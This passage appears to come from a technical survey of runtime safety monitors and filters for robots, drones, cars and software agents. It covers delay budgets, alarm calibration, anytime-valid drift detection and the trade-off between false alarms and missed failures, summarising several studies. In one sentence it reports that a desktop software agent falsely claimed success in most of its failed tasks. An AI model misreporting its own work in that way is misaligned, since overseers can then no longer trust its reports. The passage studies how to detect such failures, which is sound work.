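Contact begins only after 0.25 seconds of lag because shorter lags use up only spare floor space. Past this threshold, each extra millisecond shortens the available braking distance by 2 mm. Impact speed rises fastest just past the threshold. Increasing the lag from 0.25 to 0.26 seconds adds 0.28 m/s, while increasing it from 0.50 to 0.51 seconds adds less than 0.03 m/s. Impact energy rises linearly with lag once contact begins, so an engineer who measures harm by energy will see a kink in the curve instead of a jump.

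The delay budget can shrink even if the monitor doesn't change. At 2.2 m/s, the same trigger distance leaves only 0.13 seconds, and at 2.45 m/s it leaves nothing. Brakes that are 20% weaker cut the budget in half, so a vehicle with a steady lag of 0.2 seconds could pass every test with new brakes and start hitting obstacles a year later, when the brakes have worn. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1 m/s covers a metre while it brakes, so a trigger at 1.5 m would be too late even with no lag.

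### Adding up the lag

The lag to compare with the budget runs from the event to the moment the fallback takes effect:

$$L = t_{sense} + t_{compute} + t_{communicate} + t_{switch} + t_{actuate}.$$

For the warehouse vehicle, the sum might look like this:

| Stage | Typical | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next scan, at 10 scans a second | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Computing the verdict | 15 ms | 40 ms |
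| Sending it to the brake controller | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Switching to the fallback | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Brakes taking hold | 50 ms | 60 ms |
| Total | 125 ms | 230 ms |

The typical total delay is half the budget, and the worst case is only 20 ms under it. A skipped scan adds 100 ms. The vehicle would still stop in time on a typical cycle, but in the worst case it would hit the obstacle at 0.8 m/s.

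A monitor's slowest run can take much longer than its average run. Jäger and colleagues found that the calculations in their Simplex monitor took 0.0281 ms on average but 4.13 ms in the slowest run, about 147 times as long. That was only 8% of their 50 ms control period, but they still call for a formal timing analysis because the slowest run in a test may not be the slowest possible.

A monitor also can't use the whole control cycle. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), which concerns AI that manages telecommunication networks, points out that producing a decision and carrying it out take up part of the cycle. It proposes running only the essential checks before each action and using deeper analysis to inform later cycles.

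Lag often comes mainly from sources other than computing. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), software agents adjust a mobile network while an arbiter settles conflicts between them. The full loop took about 7 seconds, mostly because the agents acted only once every 5 seconds. Delivering a command to the network took a median of 265 ms, and the arbiter's computing time was negligible.

*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* requires the remaining safe time to exceed the longest computing time plus one sampling period, because the system must stay safe while the current check finishes and until the next one. The proof allows no time for switching, so a designer has to add the switching time and the time the brakes need to take hold.

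### A measured budget on a real drone

Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, timed the whole chain on a 2 kg drone that dodges thrown balls. Processing one radar frame took 13.65 ms. The median time from first tracking a ball to deciding to dodge was 61 ms indoors, and the median total up to the avoidance command was 75 ms. The dodge itself needs about another 0.33 seconds. They combine these times into a critical distance,

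$$d_{crit} = R + v_c\,(t_{lat} + t_{evade}),$$

where $R$ is the combined radius of the drone and the obstacle (0.8 m in their tests), $v_c$ is the closing speed, $t_{lat}$ is the time up to the command and $t_{evade}$ is the time the dodge takes. If the drone reacts before the ball is this close, it has time to get clear. For a ball approaching at 6 m/s and an immediate decision, the critical distance is 2.84 m. In one flight in the dark, the decision took 0.22 seconds, which added a metre.

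A longer detection range helped more than faster computing. A sensor that was 10 ms quicker would shorten the critical distance by only 15 cm at the highest closing speed they recorded, 14.6 m/s. Their radar triggered a dodge at an average of 8 to 9.5 m when the drone hovered outdoors, compared with about 3 m for an earlier system with a faster camera. But the time left to react also depends on closing speed. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), a study of camera-based collision avoidance between aircraft, calculates that its cameras can reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 m and a larger aircraft at 525 m. In a head-on approach, the larger aircraft leaves less time to react, 13.1 seconds compared with 14.4, because it closes twice as fast.

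The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor encounters, even though it reacted later than the critical distance allowed in 5 of the indoor flights and in 7 of the 15 outdoor encounters in which it was flying forward. The formula assumes a head-on ball and ignores the drone's braking, so reacting too late for the formula to guarantee avoidance doesn't necessarily cause a collision. With only 59 encounters, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%.

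### Keeping the filter close to the robot

The age of a safety filter's data depends on where the filter runs. Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, simulated a three-jointed robot arm that had to pass two obstacles while a remote planner sent it instructions over a network. The planner worked in 50 ms steps, and the network delay ranged from three to six steps. They ran each set-up 50 times at each of four delay settings. With a safety filter at the robot, where measurements were fresh, 96% to 100% of runs were safe. When the remote planner enforced the same safety condition using predicted positions, the share of safe runs fell from 92% at the shortest delay to 64% at the longest.

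Their analysis shows how a gradual loss can lead to a sudden failure. In the simplest case, where errors add up from step to step, a filter with data $n$ steps old can tolerate $1/(n+1)$ as much disturbance per step as one with fresh data. The tolerance shrinks gradually as the delay grows, but the guarantee fails once the tolerance drops below the disturbances the robot meets.

The local filter intervened late and abruptly, typically within a few hundredths of a millimetre of the safety boundary. Using both filters kept all 200 runs safe, with smoother motion. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) delayed obstacle updates in simulation and found that old data can also affect a filter on the robot itself.

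### A drone swarm that outgrows its radio channel

In *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on a delay threshold. They simulated 25, 50 or 100 drones flying through a 2.31 m wide gate in a wall to a shared goal on the other side. A routing layer gave each drone a velocity towards the goal, and a safety filter based on a control barrier function adjusted that velocity to keep the drones apart.

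The drones located each other over one radio channel, taking turns with one slot each. With 5 ms slots, a full round, called a frame, lasts 125 ms for 25 drones and 500 ms for 100, so adding drones can be enough to exceed the swarm's delay budget.

The filter tried to keep neighbours at least 0.70 m apart, and the researchers counted a collision when two drones came within 0.30 m. The filter could therefore tolerate a position error of 0.40 m, which gives a budget of

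$$\frac{0.70 - 0.30}{v_{rel}},$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the speed of two drones relative to each other. At a frame period of 200 ms, the first contacts happened at relative speeds of 4.0 to 5.1 m/s, which implies a budget of 78 to 100 ms.

The table gives the average share of drones that collided at some point in a run.

| Frame period | 25 drones | 50 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 125 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
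| 150 ms | 0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 250 ms | 7% | 48% | 95% |

The first row covers 250 runs without a collision, so the average chance of a collision per run is below 1.2% with 95% confidence. The 25-drone swarm had no collisions up to 175 ms. These limits are longer than the calculated budget because the calculation assumes all data is a full frame old, while the average age is half a frame.

Swarms with the same measurement noise but no delay did not collide at any size, so delay caused the collisions. Crowding explains only part of the difference between sizes. When the smaller swarms started as tightly packed as the largest one, their collision shares at a 250 ms delay rose to 19% for 25 drones and 54% for 50, still well below the largest swarm's 95%.

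### Why the routing layer could use old data

The routing layer received the same outdated positions as the filter, but the number of drones reaching the goal per second fell by at most a tenth. Most of the route came from a plan computed before the flight, which did not use neighbours' positions. During the flight, each drone adjusted its route only to avoid congestion, based on the average density of drones within 5 m. A crowd that moves together has much the same density in an outdated snapshot as in a new one. With 100 drones and two gates, outdated data raised the typical error in this density from 8% to 40%, but inside crowds the estimates were only 3% too low on average.

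The filter did not benefit from this averaging, because it had to keep each pair of drones apart. With 100 drones and a frame of half a second, the typical error in a close neighbour's position was 44 cm, more than the 40 cm the filter could tolerate.

To confirm this, the researchers gave predictions of the neighbours' current positions to one layer, both or neither. These are the shares of drones that collided in the version with two gates, using a small neural network as the predictor:

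| Layer that received predictions | 50 drones, 250 ms | 100 drones, 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35% | 100% |
| Routing only | 35% | 100% |
| Filter only | 0.4% | 11% |
| Both | 0.4% | 8% |

The routing layer still mattered for safety. Switching off the congestion adjustment raised collisions among 50 drones without prediction from 35% to 53%. The adjustment had spread the drones out before they reached the gates, so the filter needed to act less often.

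### Why lasting errors lower the limit

In the main simulations, each distance measurement had a random error, typically about 10 cm, which the simulator redrew every 10 ms. About 1 in 100,000 errors was large enough to use up the 40 cm margin. The 100 drones made about 100,000 neighbour measurements a second, so an error that large occurred about once a second, but a drone could move at most 8 cm before the simulator redrew the error.

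A real receiver keeps each measurement until the neighbour's next broadcast, so an error lasts for a whole frame. If the error makes the neighbour seem 15 cm further away than it is, only 25 cm of the margin remains to cover the delay. At a relative speed of 5 m/s, the tolerable delay falls from 80 ms to 50 ms.

In swarms of 100 drones, none collided at delays of 75, 100 or 125 ms until the researchers held the noise constant for a whole frame. Then 0.2% of the drones collided at 75 ms, 6.3% at 100 ms and 48% at 125 ms. Held noise without delay caused no collisions in 30 runs. An engineer who tests noise and delay separately could therefore pass a system that fails when both occur together.

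### Prediction and wider margins

Mikołajczyk and colleagues then tested ways to compensate for the delay. One predictor fitted a straight line to a neighbour's last four broadcasts and extended it to the present. This lengthened the tolerable frame period by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, while a neural network lengthened it by a factor of about 2.3. But a frame period counted as tolerable if up to 5% of the drones collided, which would be a poor safety standard for a real swarm.

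The network's advantage mostly disappeared under held noise. With 100 drones, both predictors then kept collisions at or below 5% up to a frame period of 175 ms. When the delay was short, the network slightly increased collisions. With 50 drones at 125 ms, 0.4% collided when the network was used and none did without it, because its prediction errors were more dangerous than the small delay it corrected. The researchers recommend switching prediction on only when the delay exceeds what the swarm can tolerate without it. That requires the system to measure its own delay reliably.

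Poor predictors did more harm than the delay. One predictor fitted a line through only the last two broadcasts, which turned measurement noise into large errors in speed. With a 250 ms delay, collisions among 50 drones rose from 48% to 84%. Another predictor assumed that neighbours followed the planned route at the planned speed. Congestion slowed them to about half that speed, so drones gave way to neighbours that were not there, and most never reached the goal.

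*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) gives the conditions under which a safety filter can use prediction to compensate for a delay $\tau$ before commands take effect. If the prediction is exact, the filter can apply its usual safety condition to the predicted state. Otherwise, it needs an extra margin for the prediction error. In either case, the system must stay safe for the first $\tau$ seconds, before any of the filter's commands can take effect.

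A wider margin increases the delay budget, but in the swarm it also increased collisions. When the filter's minimum separation was 0.7 m, 48% of the 50 drones collided. At 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 m, the shares were 72%, 69% and 63%. The drones could not keep the wider spacing in front of a 2.31 m gate. When the filter could not satisfy all its constraints, it relaxed them just enough to find a velocity. It did this in 1% of decisions at 0.7 m and 12% at 1.3 m, most often where the drones were most crowded. Wider margins also cut the flow of drones to the goal by a third to three-fifths. The warehouse vehicle could use a wider margin in an open aisle, but would face the same problem in a crowded loading bay.

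The simulation shows where collisions begin more reliably than how many follow. Drones that collide fly on undamaged, so they can collide again and still count as reaching the goal. A real swarm would lose drones after the first few contacts, so the researchers treat the steep rise beyond the limit as an indication rather than a forecast of losses. The simulated drones also move in only two dimensions and change velocity instantly, whereas real drones would use up part of the margin while slowing down. The researchers tested held noise only with 100 drones and a single gate, and had trained the neural network on an earlier version of the controller.

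### Smoothing that takes away the filter's control

Since noise uses up the margin and makes predictions less accurate, an engineer might smooth the measurements before they reach the safety filter. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) shows that smoothing can disable the filter completely.

The warehouse vehicle can illustrate the reason. Let $h$ be its true distance to an obstacle and $\tilde h$ the smoothed distance. A simple smoother moves $\tilde h$ towards $h$ at a rate set by $\omega$:

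$$\dot{\tilde h} = \omega\,(h - \tilde h), \qquad \ddot{\tilde h} = \omega\,(\dot h - \dot{\tilde h}).$$

The brakes control acceleration, which appears in $\ddot h$, the second derivative of the true distance. The second derivative of the smoothed distance contains only speeds, so it doesn't depend on the braking command. If a filter's condition uses this second derivative and isn't already met, no braking command can satisfy it.

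Malik simulated a similar system 50 times, with a command that controlled the rate of change of acceleration. When the measurements were smoothed first, the system stayed safe in none of the runs and ended up an average of 176 m past the boundary. Whenever the filter's calculation had no solution, the simulation carried out the original unsafe command, so the filter failed open. Without smoothing, standard filters kept the system safe in 64% of runs. A small extra margin raised this to 100%, but the commands still swung violently back and forth. Malik's method smooths part of the safety condition but not the effect of the command. It kept the system safe in every run and cut the swings by 99%.

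The 0% rate follows from the algebra, so any test in which the filter had to act would reveal the mistake. Lag from smoothing is harder to notice. Even if the filter keeps its control, a smoother with Malik's setting of 14 radians per second lags about 71 ms behind a steadily approaching obstacle, which would use more than a quarter of the warehouse vehicle's delay budget.

One version of Malik's method, with a different smoother, crossed the boundary in 8% of runs. The extra noise this smoother let through is a more likely explanation than lag, the cause Malik gives. The published coefficients give this smoother a lag of about 71 ms for slow changes, compared with 214 ms for the version that never crossed.

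### Barriers that depend on the time

Some safety requirements apply for a set period, such as staying a metre apart for the next 0.35 seconds. One way to enforce them is a barrier whose required distance changes with the time on a local clock. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (Malik, 2026) compared such a barrier with a fixed one in simulations of two robots on crossing paths, each with a top speed of 1 m/s. The robots had to stay 1.0 m apart while the network delayed their data by a random 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Over 30 runs, the average separation fell to about 0.78 m with the time-dependent barrier and stayed at about 1.5 m with the fixed one.

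However, the two barriers had different margins. The fixed one required 1.7 m, while the other's requirement could shrink to the 1.0 m minimum. The extra 0.7 m allows for 0.35 seconds of delay even if the robots drive straight at each other, so the margin alone could explain much of the difference. A fair comparison would give both barriers the same margin.

Malik's case against time-dependent barriers is stronger for clock faults. If a correction sets the clock back while the required distance is shrinking, the required distance increases at once, although neither robot has moved. The robots may then already be too close, with no permitted command that can restore the distance in time. A fixed barrier avoids this because it does not use the clock, but it still needs enough spare distance to allow for the age of its data.

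## Setting the alarm threshold and noticing when it is wrong

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Calibration means choosing the threshold so that the alarm goes off at an intended rate. Typically, an engineer collects scores from safe runs, known as validation data, and picks the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. But when the lighting, the floor or the policy changes, the scores can shift while the threshold stays the same.

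Suppose the warehouse monitor scores every trip. Safe trips average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and trips heading for an accident average 3 with the same spread. With a threshold of 1.645, the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of safe trips and misses 9% of trips heading for an accident. The table shows what happens if a new scanner shifts every score by the same amount.

| Shift in every score | False alarms | Misses |
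|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 36% |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 0 | 5% | 9% |
| +0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| +1 | 26% | 1% |

Missed accidents and needless stops both change smoothly with drift, but staff could easily mistake a downward drift for an improvement. At a drift of −0.5, the monitor misses more than twice as many accidents, but people notice only that there are fewer needless stops.

### Good ranking with the wrong alarm rate

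In every row of the table, a trip heading for an accident scores higher than a safe one 98% of the time. Researchers call this probability the AUROC and often use it to compare monitors. It depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can't use it to check whether a threshold is in the right place.

*RESCUE* describes a monitor for simulated robot arms that read the internal signals of the robot's policy and ranked failures well. The researchers set its threshold for a per-run false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks held out for testing. A simpler monitor, which measured how long the robot's hand had gone without moving more than a centimetre, had a rate of 7.25% on new runs of familiar tasks. The two monitors differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the new tasks.

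A high AUROC can also be an artefact of the test. All the failures in this study were runs that reached a 220-step time limit, so a score that only counted steps separated them perfectly from the successes. Scoring only an early part of each run lowered the simpler monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

Calibration worked better in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which monitored a software agent doing tasks on a desktop computer. The agent wrongly reported success in 64 of 71 failed tasks. *CURA* calibrated the alarm on successful runs only, starting with a threshold that was very hard to trigger and loosening it for as long as the data showed, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate stayed within a 10% limit. The actual rate was 6.6%. The alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run, but the calibration doesn't guarantee that it will catch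 any particular share of failures.

### How long an alarm remains useful

An alarm must also come while the run can still succeed. To find out how long that is, *RESCUE* saved the complete simulation state every 8 or 10 steps in 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed. It restored about 10,000 of these states and ran each one forward several times with small random disturbances. In some branches the policy carried on, while in others a short script first paused the arm, released any object it was holding and backed away. The resulting 128,340 branches gave a cautious estimate of the chance of success from each state. *RESCUE* then looked for the latest point in each failed run at which that chance was at least 50%.

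One policy failed 66 times on the harder set of tasks. Only 14 of those runs had any point from which carrying on would probably have worked, and the last such point came at a median of step 44 of 220. When the recovery script was also an option, 34 runs had a point from which one of the two would probably have worked, and the median rose to step 64. In two set-ups with a deliberately weakened policy, recovery was less likely with the script than if the policy carried on.

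If the policy carried on, every monitor gave its alarm too late in more than half of the failures that had a point after which recovery was no longer possible. Much of that lateness occurs because the chance of recovery ends early. For the policy above, an alarm at a random moment would have been late about 73% of the time.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even a timely alarm can do more harm than good. The study calculates this trade-off for one simple response, which is to stop, reset the scene and try again. It measures losses in resets and counts the running time of a typical successful run as 0.1 resets.

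Let $p$ be the share of attempts that would fail and $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches. A failed attempt lasts $T_f$ steps, the alarm comes at step $t_d$ on average, and each step costs $c$. The scene needs a reset after a failure whether or not the monitor intervenes, so an early stop saves only running time. The expected saving per attempt is

$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d).$$

A false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. It costs one reset plus $C$, the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start. It also saves the rest of the interrupted attempt, which would have ended at step $T_s$ but stopped at step $t_{fa}$. If the false-alarm rate among otherwise successful attempts is $f$, the expected loss per attempt is

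$$(1-p)\,f\,\big[1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})\big].$$

Setting the saving equal to the loss gives the break-even rate:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})}.$$

On the set of tasks with 66 failures, about 137 of every 1,000 attempts would fail. The simpler monitor, which checks for lack of movement, catches 121 of these at step 133 on average, saving 87 steps each. Each step counts as about 0.001 resets, so the monitor saves about 11 resets in total. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.24 resets: 1 for the reset and 0.30 for the fresh start, minus 0.06 for the time saved. The savings therefore offset fewer than nine false alarms among the 863 attempts that would have succeeded, which gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%. At its actual rate of 7.25%, the monitor raises about 63 false alarms and loses about 67 resets overall. For the other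 policy, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Even an ideal detector, which catches every failure at the first step, would have to raise very few false alarms to be useful. It would save all 220 steps of a failed attempt, equivalent to about 0.23 resets. One false alarm wastes more than five times that amount, and successful attempts outnumber failures by more than six to one. The ideal detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate between 2.0% and 3.3%, depending on the policy and when the false alarms occur.

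Compared with never intervening, a rule that used no sensors and ended any attempt still running at step 168 added only 0.004 resets per completed task. The simpler monitor added 0.084. Monitoring reduced resets in some tests where failures were common. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts, the monitor that read the policy's internal signals reduced resets by 0.043 per completed task.

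### When failures cause damage

The break-even rate was so low partly because the failures did no damage. Suppose each failure also causes damage worth $D$ resets, and that stopping at the alarm prevents it. Each caught failure then saves an extra $D$ resets, but the expected loss from a fresh start also rises, by $pD/(1-p)$, because new attempts can fail too.

If the damage is as bad as one reset, the break-even false-alarm rate in the worked example rises from 1% to about 11%, and the monitor's actual rate of 7.25% becomes acceptable. If the damage is as bad as ten resets, the break-even rate is about 50%. However large the damage, the break-even rate cannot exceed $d$, the share of failures the monitor catches. This is because a false alarm replaces an attempt that would have succeeded with one that might fail, so the alarm helps only if it goes off more often in failures than in successes.

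These figures assume that the alarm comes before the damage. An alarm at step 133 is too late if the robot dropped a glass at step 40. A needless stop delays the warehouse vehicle by only a few seconds, while a collision could injure someone, so the break-even rate would be far higher for the vehicle than in the robot-arm study.

### Assuming too little or too much sensor error

Some safety filters rely on an assumed limit on sensor error, which can also be too low or too high. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) shows the effects of both mistakes in a simulation. In each episode, about 65 delivery drones followed fixed routes, and a learned policy told each one every second to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones coming within 100 m of each other counted as a near collision.

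They degraded the satellite positioning on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, each position could be wrong by 60 m along each axis and each speed by 2 m/s. The errors always hid danger by making other drones seem further away or less likely to converge.

Both filters assume a level of degradation and calculate the most dangerous traffic consistent with it. At an assumed level of 0.7, the calculation moves two drones up to 84 m closer together. The observation filter gives this worst case to the policy as input and lets it respond. The action filter leaves the policy's input unchanged, but checks the proposed action against a control barrier function in the worst case and replaces the action if it fails.

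The table gives near collisions per episode with the observation filter set to 0.7.

| True degradation | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

With good positioning, the filter raised near collisions from about two to about eight in 100 episodes. That difference could be due to chance, but the filter also increased near collisions in good conditions when it assumed a level of 1.0, so the harm is probably real. A policy will brake for conflicts that don't exist if its inputs place neighbours much closer than they are.

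An assumed degradation level of 0.1 was far too low, because near collisions approached the rate seen with no filter once true degradation reached 0.25. A moderate underestimate did much less harm. The filter set to 0.7 still prevented 89% of near collisions when the true level was 1. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7 to 1.0 for streets between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs. A drone that flies between the two would need to change its setting or use a compromise value.

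The action filter gave almost no benefit at any assumed level. At an assumed level of 1.0, it overrode nearly every action when degradation was low, yet the number of near collisions did not fall. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the barrier looks one second ahead, whereas the policy has learned to resolve encounters over many steps, so overriding one action can spoil the whole manoeuvre. Giving closing speed more weight in the barrier made the results worse, and at the highest weight the drones did worse than with no filter.

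Even so, they see a case for action filters, which can come with a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. A certification authority may require such a guarantee. The observation filter is only as safe as the policy's response to the observations it receives. They also note that barriers trained together with the policy have worked well in other studies. Their own barrier was hand-designed, added after training, and limited to three possible actions.

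### Calibrating an alarm on recorded faults

An earlier method limits the miss rate by calibrating on examples of faults. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, built it for vehicles that rely on a camera. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead at every step and carries out only the first command. Their version also keeps a fallback plan that reaches a safe state without the camera. Both plans must start with the same command, so the fallback is still possible if the alarm goes off at the next step. The alarm must go off no later than the first perception fault, meaning the first camera error larger than the planner allows for.

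To calibrate the alarm, they recorded complete runs and kept one number from each run with a fault: the anomaly score at the first fault. Suppose there are 99 such scores and the designer accepts a 5% risk. The alarm then goes off at any score above the fifth lowest. If the conditions haven't changed, the score of a new fault is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls too low to trigger the alarm about 5% of the time. This is conformal calibration. The general bound is

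$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV},$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen risk and $n$ is the number of recorded faults. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much first faults in service differ from those in the calibration data. It runs from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap.

One score per run is enough to cover the whole run, because an alarm at the first fault is always in time. The method therefore does not have to model how successive camera images depend on each other.

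The alarm was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The perception network had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. After calibration on 100 runs, the miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk setting across 900 new runs, and false alarms were close to zero at the 5% setting. At the 10% setting, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the alarm triggered the fallback would otherwise have ended in failure.

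The TV term is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller, with a perfect monitor triggering the fallback. If one in ten faults in service is a kind missing from the calibration data, TV is about 0.1, and the bound in the example rises from 6% to 16%. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the share of new faults, but a designer cannot measure that share before the faults occur.

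### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

An engineer could test every day whether a monitor's calibration has changed, but repeated testing produces false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a daily test with a 5% error rate will almost certainly give a false alarm within a year, and would give 18 on average.

Several methods from 2026 solve this by accumulating evidence in a way that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the example of a robot that sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. Suppose such surprises should occur in at most 10% of checks. Start with an evidence score of 1, multiply it by 2.8 after each surprise, and multiply it by 0.8 after every other check. If the 10% figure is right, the average multiplier is

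$$0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however long the run lasts. More generally, an alarm at $1/\alpha$ has at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever being false. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires this limit to hold for every process that fits the designer's model, so the designer can specify a range of normal behaviour.

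Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. If surprises rise from 10% to 30% of checks, the score typically reaches 20 after about 20 checks. If they rise only to 15%, reaching 20 takes about 245 checks, even with the best choice of multipliers.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in experiments for *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. A certificate here is a function of the system's state whose expected value must fall at a required rate for the safety proof to hold. When the researchers weakened a controller's commands by 5%, the certificate failed at every step, yet each of three monitors detected the problem in fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened the commands by 20%, all three monitors detected the problem in every run, with medians of 1,349 to 2,264 observations before detection. They also prove that, for one betting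 rule, the number of observations sufficient for detection grows with the inverse square of the violation's size.

The certificate can also fail in only some states. In a simulated building that lost 12% of its heating, two of the three monitors never raised an alarm. The third gave more weight to past observations from similar states and detected the problem in every run.

Farran applies the approach to calibration itself. For each outcome, the method computes the probability that the model assigned to a value that low or lower, then checks for changes in the distribution of these probabilities. It detects only changes, so it never flags a model that has been consistently overconfident from the start. The signal also fades after a change, because the new behaviour gradually enters the record that the method uses for comparison.

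### Stopping a robot arm before it leaves its workspace

Gathering evidence uses up the delay budget. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* shows how much this matters in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. The experiment covers three tasks, ten starting positions per task, and six faults, such as commands rotated by 90 to 180 degrees or a steady push on the arm's hand.

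They ran all 180 combinations without a protective stop and then with the stop at three alarm thresholds, each ending at 10 after 300 steps. The false-alarm limits below follow from their formula.

| Alarm threshold during the run | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No protective stop | n/a | 46% |
| Starts at 546 and falls to 10 | 10% | 36% |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 22% |
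| Starts at 3.7 and rises to 10 | 27% | 11% |

The lowest starting threshold prevented the most exits but had the weakest limit on false alarms. In practice, no fault-free run raised an alarm. The stop reduced completed tasks only from 12 to 10, because the faulty arm rarely finished its task anyway.

Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. This kind of monitor therefore also needs a faster check for sudden faults, such as a direct limit on the arm's position.

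An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the system, but the system may still be safe. In one of the simpler systems in the study, 47% of runs raised an alarm after a disturbance, and none became unsafe. Those alarms were statistically correct, but an operator would see each stop as unnecessary.

The limit also applies to each run separately, so at 10% per run, 100 healthy runs could produce ten false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 10%, the designer would have to raise the constant threshold from 10 to 1,000. Evidence that grows at a steady rate would then take three times as long to trigger the alarm.

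### Adjusting the safety margin while driving

A filter can also widen its margin when its predictions get worse. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The filter predicts the car's state a tenth of a second ahead and leaves a margin for error. The initial margin is 0.092, in the filter's own units, because 90% of the errors in 500 calibration steps were no larger than that. The adaptive version recalculates the margin every ten steps from recent errors but never sets it below 0.092. It also drops vehicle models that fit recent driving poorly.

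The tests covered 12 controllers, with changes in the car's mass, the slope of the road and how strongly the car responded to commands. A run counted as safe if the car kept the required following distance throughout.

| Filter | Safe runs out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| Standard filter with one vehicle model | 1,785 (74%) |
| Fixed margin of 0.092 | 2,133 (89%) |
| Adaptive margin | 2,262 (94%) |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 2,287 (95%) |
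| Robust filter with eight vehicle models | 2,375 (99%) |

None of these filters allowed a collision, so the unsafe runs were ones in which the car followed too closely.

In a separate check, the 0.092 margin covered the error in 97% of single steps but not throughout any complete 500-step run. More than 97% of the large errors occurred while the car in front was braking or accelerating, because the predictor treated that car's speed as constant. Every full run included hard braking, which pushed the error to about 0.4. Later, adding braking and acceleration to the predictor reduced the largest error to 0.0035, well within the 0.092 margin.

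The adaptive filter starts each run with the small margin and widens it only after recording larger errors, so it provides little protection against the first hard braking. In another test, a fixed margin chosen in advance kept 162 of 180 runs safe and the adaptive one kept 158 safe, but the difference could be due to chance. Updating the margin during a run also loses the formal guarantee, which Zhou and colleagues prove only for single steps under stated conditions.

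### Changes that break each guarantee

A designer needs to know which changes in service would invalidate a guarantee. The table lists the main ones.

| Method | What it limits | What breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | False alarms per run | New tasks, software or agents that make successful runs look different |
| Zongo and Wei, action filter | Loss of the safety margin | Position errors above the assumed limit, or false headings that make a head-on approach look like a crossing |
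| Sinha and colleagues | Missed first faults | New kinds of fault, or a different mix of conditions or controller |
| Farran | The chance of ever raising a false alarm | Outcomes that depend on each other, such as successive images of one scene |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | The chance of ever raising a false alarm | A wrong limit on how far the certificate can fall between observations, or a sensor that misreports the state |
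| *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* | False alarms per run | A sensor that misreports the state |
| Zhou and colleagues, fixed margin | Safety violations at a single step | Larger prediction errors than in calibration, or emergency braking that doesn't satisfy the filter's condition |

Four of these methods limit only false alarms. A monitor that has stopped working satisfies that limit perfectly, because it never raises an alarm.

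## Training a policy that does not depend on its monitor

When a monitor stops working and nobody notices, safety depends on how often the learned policy proposes something unsafe. Training can raise that rate. Engineers often switch the shield on during training because trial and error would otherwise damage the robot, so the policy may never encounter the consequences of an unsafe action.

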